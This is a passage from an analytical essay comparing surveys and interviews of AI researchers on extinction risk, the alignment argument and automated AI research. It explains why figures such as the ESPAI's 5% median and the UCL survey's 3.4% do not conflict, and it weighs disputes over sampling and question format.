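AI has since reached some of the milestones that Field's interviewees named. Several cited tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5, released shortly before the interviews, which succeeded half the time at tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes. One company researcher considered 40 hours an important level and thought it might be five doublings away, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months. AI reached that level in about 15 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Another interviewee wanted to see AI train a model with very little human help.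 Field's later article describes a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly changes the code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change.

The milestones that depend on judgment are further off. One interviewee said that AI getting better at evaluating research ideas would signal an approaching explosion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. This is roughly the gap between ideas and execution that the 15 participants had described. The article also mentions a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Another participant had proposed watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, which is a different measure and a much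 higher threshold.

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warned in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research. The letter had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026), so the concern Field recorded extends well beyond the 11 current and former lab employees interviewed. The number doesn't show what share of lab employees agree, because nobody counted those who saw the letter and chose not to sign. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, though a sceptic could reply that claiming to be close to automating research helps promote both companies.

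## Why survey percentages and interview answers differ

In 2023 the median ESPAI respondent gave a 5% chance that very advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 3.4% named existential risk. In Gates's interviews, 42% of the people who judged the alignment argument never accepted it.

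A researcher could put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, worry most about something else and reject the alignment argument without contradiction, because a probability, a priority and a verdict on an argument are different things. The results may also differ because of who chose to answer, but that effect is harder to measure.

### Where the 5% comes from

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, or an equivalent reward, for about 16 minutes' work. They released the results in January 2024, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published them in October 2025.

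Besides the question about five long-run outcomes, respondents got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random, near the end of the survey.

| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
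| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause this within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

All four questions cover more than extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, acknowledged this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and Grace thought shortening the result to "risk of extinction" could mislead people.

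The medians are also inconsistent with each other. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10% from loss of control of AI and 5% from AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Each person saw only one of these questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

AI Impacts argues that if people give a narrow version of the risk a 5% chance, the group as a whole must put the general risk at 5% or more. By that reasoning, their estimate of the general risk should be at least 10%, but people gave a lower figure when Grace and colleagues asked about it directly.

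A median also hides how much people disagree. The mean for the general question about AI advances was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, because a minority gave much higher numbers. A median can also stay the same when opinions change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave the "extremely bad" outcome at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as in 2016. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median stays at 5% as long as at least half give 5% or more and fewer than half give 10% or more.

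In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33) therefore held both views.

The widely cited percentages are from 2023. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle sums up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

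### Russell's argument as a survey question

Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's version of the alignment argument. In 2023, 41% called the problem it describes very important, and another 13% called it one of the most important in the field. The combined 54% is close to the 58% of Gates's interviewees who at some point called the alignment argument valid.

The similarity is partly a coincidence, because calling a problem important is easier than accepting the argument's conclusion. An engineer can consider metal fatigue a very important problem and still expect a bridge to stand.

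Most respondents (57%) thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today. Similarly, most of Gates's interviewees who accepted the argument and said whether they would work on alignment had been unwilling to.

No ESPAI question presented the instrumental incentives argument. The closest question listed 11 traits that some leading AI systems might have in 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. This suggests more doubt about the instrumental incentives argument than about the alignment argument, but a respondent could also have thought that systems capable enough to seek power would arrive after 2043.

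Respondents did judge one other argument, a version of the feedback argument for an intelligence explosion. In this version, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about a dramatic acceleration within two years of machines surpassing people at every task, the median was only 20%. The shorter period explains some of the gap. Reading a plausible chain of reasoning may also have raised respondents' estimates, and Gates's interviewees had heard much more reasoning than any survey respondent.

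### What researchers worry about most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about their worries, not for forecasts. They collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint repository since 2020, and emailed a random 99,516 of them without offering payment. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and the final data came from 4,260 people, 77% of them at universities or research organizations. This population is broader than the ESPAI's because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study AI.

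Overall, 87% of respondents said AI's benefits outweigh or roughly equal its risks, and 9% said the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O'Donovan and colleagues read the 3,718 answers and gave each up to three tags. The most common tags were malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). "Alignment and control" applied to 4.0% of answers, or about 149 people, and "existential risk" to 3.4%, or about 126.

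With about 50 tags, almost every topic looks small. An answer about AI taking over could have been tagged as existential risk, alignment, disempowerment, advanced AI or safety. Those five tags together reach at most 12%, which is more than malicious use alone, but malicious use, misuse and misinformation together reach up to 29%. Worries about what people do with AI are therefore more common whether the tags are counted separately or combined.

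The UCL team's article about the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, has the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". This overstates the result, which suggests only that existential risk is rarely a researcher's *biggest* worry. Few drivers would name a tunnel fire as their biggest worry on the road, but the rest may still be concerned about tunnel fires.

Expectations about AGI explain only part of the low figure. Among the roughly half of respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable, 5% put existential risk or alignment first, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

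The ESPAI respondents had similar priorities. In 2023, 1,345 of them rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. AI making it easy to spread false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the scenarios by extreme concern. This is the best evidence that the two surveys don't conflict, because the 5% and the worry about misinformation come from the same group of researchers.

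In a third survey with a similar result, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) asked 2,352 AI scientists about risks and benefits and grouped them by their pattern of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 40.9% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive.

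The table sets these results beside the earlier ones.

| Study and date of fieldwork | Question, shortened | Type of answer | People | Response rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates, February–March 2022 | Is the alignment argument valid? | Spoken, then tagged | 95 | Usually under 5% | 58% said valid at some point, 61% invalid |
| Michael and colleagues, May–June 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war? | Agree or disagree | 327 | About 5% of the target population | 36% agreed |
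| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | How likely is an extremely bad long-run outcome? | Probability | 2,704 | 15% | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Does Russell's argument point to an important problem? | Five-step rating | A random part of the 2,778 | 15% | 54% said very important or higher |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | What one thing most worries you? | Own words, then tagged | 3,718 | 3.7% | 3.4% existential risk, 4.0% alignment and control |
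| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | Choice from a list | 4,260 | 4.3% | 87% said they outweigh or balance them |
| Bao and colleagues, published 2025 | How large are the risks and benefits? | Ratings, then sorted into types | 2,352 | 8% | 40.9% saw both as high |
| Field, published 2025 | Are catastrophic risks overstated? | Agreement from 1 to 5 | 111 | 10% | 43% agreed |
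| Field and colleagues, August–September 2025 | Is automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks? | Spoken, then tagged | 25 | 14% | 20 of 25 said yes |

### One researcher, five answers

A computer vision researcher might think AI will probably do a lot of good and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Three of those five percentage points might be for the risk that people use AI to start a war or design a virus, and two for the risk that people lose control of an AI system. She might also be almost certain that AI will keep filling the internet with false information.

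Suppose a researcher taking the ESPAI gives a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome. When the UCL team asks what worries her most, she names misinformation and says that the benefits outweigh the risks. If she qualified for the poll of NLP researchers, she would agree that a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible, because she considers a 5% chance plausible.

Then Gates calls and presents the argument that highly capable systems *will* fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. She calls the argument invalid because she expects developers to catch nearly all such failures before they do much harm. This is consistent with her 2% for losing control, since rejecting the claim that something will happen doesn't mean giving it no chance. If Grace and colleagues then showed her Russell's summary, she could still call the problem very important, because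 even a 2% chance is worth reducing.

A headline writer could accurately count her both among the researchers who see a real chance of extinction and among the nearly 97% who don't name it as their main worry.

If the 5% all referred to extinction, it would amount to 400 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people, and misinformation could hardly be worse than that. She may believe the 5% and still worry more about misinformation, because people often worry most about harm that they can already see or do something about, and the UCL question did not ask her to multiply probabilities by deaths. It's also possible that she guessed the 5% in a few seconds and would never act on it. Neither survey shows which explanation is right, so anyone who quotes the 5% as a considered forecast is assuming that she meant it.

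Her answer of 2% is unusual, since the median answer to the ESPAI question about losing control was 10%. Fear of misuse therefore probably doesn't account for most of what respondents had in mind. But a researcher who gives loss of control a 10% chance can also reject the alignment argument, because that leaves a 90% chance that people stay in control.

### The dispute over who answered

The two teams have criticized each other's methods, including their response rates. AI Impacts put the response rate at 4% for the London survey and 15% for the ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the London survey. The two London figures differ because the teams counted different people.

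| People counted | London survey, of 99,516 invited | ESPAI 2023, of 18,459 working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (17.7%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (14.4%) |
| Included in the data | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15.0%) |

On any of these counts, the ESPAI's rate is two to four times as high. Its denominator excludes 1,607 addresses that did not work, but even if they are included, 13.2% of the researchers contacted finished the survey.

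AI Impacts also objected that the UCL team had apparently discarded 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain in their 2026 paper that they used only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. That is a good reason, with no obvious connection to anyone's opinion of AI.

A response rate of 15% is low. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), one reader argued that many AI researchers don't worry much about the risks, that these people may never have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

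A fairly small difference between the researchers who responded and those who didn't could mean that the median for the whole group is below 5%. In the ESPAI, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but respondents make up only about 8.5% of the researchers with working addresses. The median for all these researchers would be below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the nonrespondents would have given at least 5%, a share nine or ten percentage points lower than among respondents. The median would probably not fall to zero, however. When Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019 about five similar outcomes, the median for the worst one was 2%.

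Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 people who did not take part. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations and those in Asia were also less likely to respond. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher estimates of the risk, so more responses from this group might have raised the survey's result. But these comparisons cover jobs and backgrounds, and researchers with the same background can disagree completely about AI risk.

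According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the survey's questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". AI Impacts replies that few people can have done this, since only 492 opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. Nearly all of them would have had to stay and give less than 5% for the median to fall just below 5%. There is more uncertainty about the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey.

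People who already worried about AI risk may have been keener to take part in the survey. AI Impacts' best reply is that the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. For these respondents, the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, so the 5% was not produced by people who were already worried.

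This does not show that people who ignored the email would have agreed. A researcher who finds speculation about the future pointless may have thought very little about AI risk and also deleted the invitation. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this." If people in that position give the same median as the whole sample, the 5% median may be closer to a first impression than to a professional judgement.

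The London survey is open to the same objections. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection, but they report no comparison with non-respondents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys of AI experts may also attract people with high hopes for the field. These people might expect more benefits, but they might also expect AGI sooner and take its dangers more seriously, so it's unclear which way this would bias the results.

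### The dispute over the questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object more to the ESPAI's questions than to its sample. They think the survey treats researchers as if they had special insight into the future, and that asking for the probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and they could add a concern of their own, so the complaint that the survey left no room for other dangers is too strong. The problem is that journalists quoted the 5% figure for extinction far more readily than the ranking of concerns.

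The two sides disagree less about the value of forecasts than it seems. AI Impacts agrees that the answers are rough guesses but gives two reasons for collecting them. The first is that they disprove an earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The second is that governments already rely on somebody's guesses when they decide how to regulate AI. The first reason holds even if every estimate is wildly inaccurate, but the second depends on researchers guessing better than other people, and there is less evidence for that.

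Researchers' forecasts can be inconsistent. In 2023, their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* by 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart.

Experts also disagree widely. The 2026 review describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. If experts disagree this much on a clearly defined question, we have little reason to treat their percentages for a vaguer one, such as the chance of extinction, as precise.

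Surveys also ask about policy in different ways. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys, but these figures don't measure a trend, because wanting to slow or stop development is different from feeling more optimistic if it slowed down.

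The most extreme effect of question format comes from a study of existential risk by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace and colleagues discuss. Some of the college graduates in the study first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to estimate the risk from AI in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who were asked in other ways.

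AI Impacts doesn't think the ESPAI's 5% really stands for a tiny probability. Someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they all had tiny probabilities in mind. Grace also knew of no other experiment with a result like this, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate.

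These are good reasons not to replace 5% with 1 in 20 million. But the point about whole numbers depends on respondents already having a probability in mind and only needing to round it. Someone who has never thought about the question may form an estimate on the spot, and the format can then influence the estimate itself. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most college graduates, which may reduce this effect, but they too gave very different dates for tasks and occupations.

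In 2022, Karger and colleagues also asked specialists for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. That eightfold difference is large, but much smaller than the effect of the question format on the college graduates. The experts' 3% is not far from the ESPAI's 5%, which covered disempowerment as well as extinction.

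Asking about events that are easier to define can make such answers clearer. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in May and June 2026 about financial losses from cybercrime, large economies sliding into authoritarianism and governments restricting the release of an AI model. Many questions told panel members to assume a particular pace of AI progress. Two people who both answer 5% to a question like that are more likely to be thinking of the same thing.
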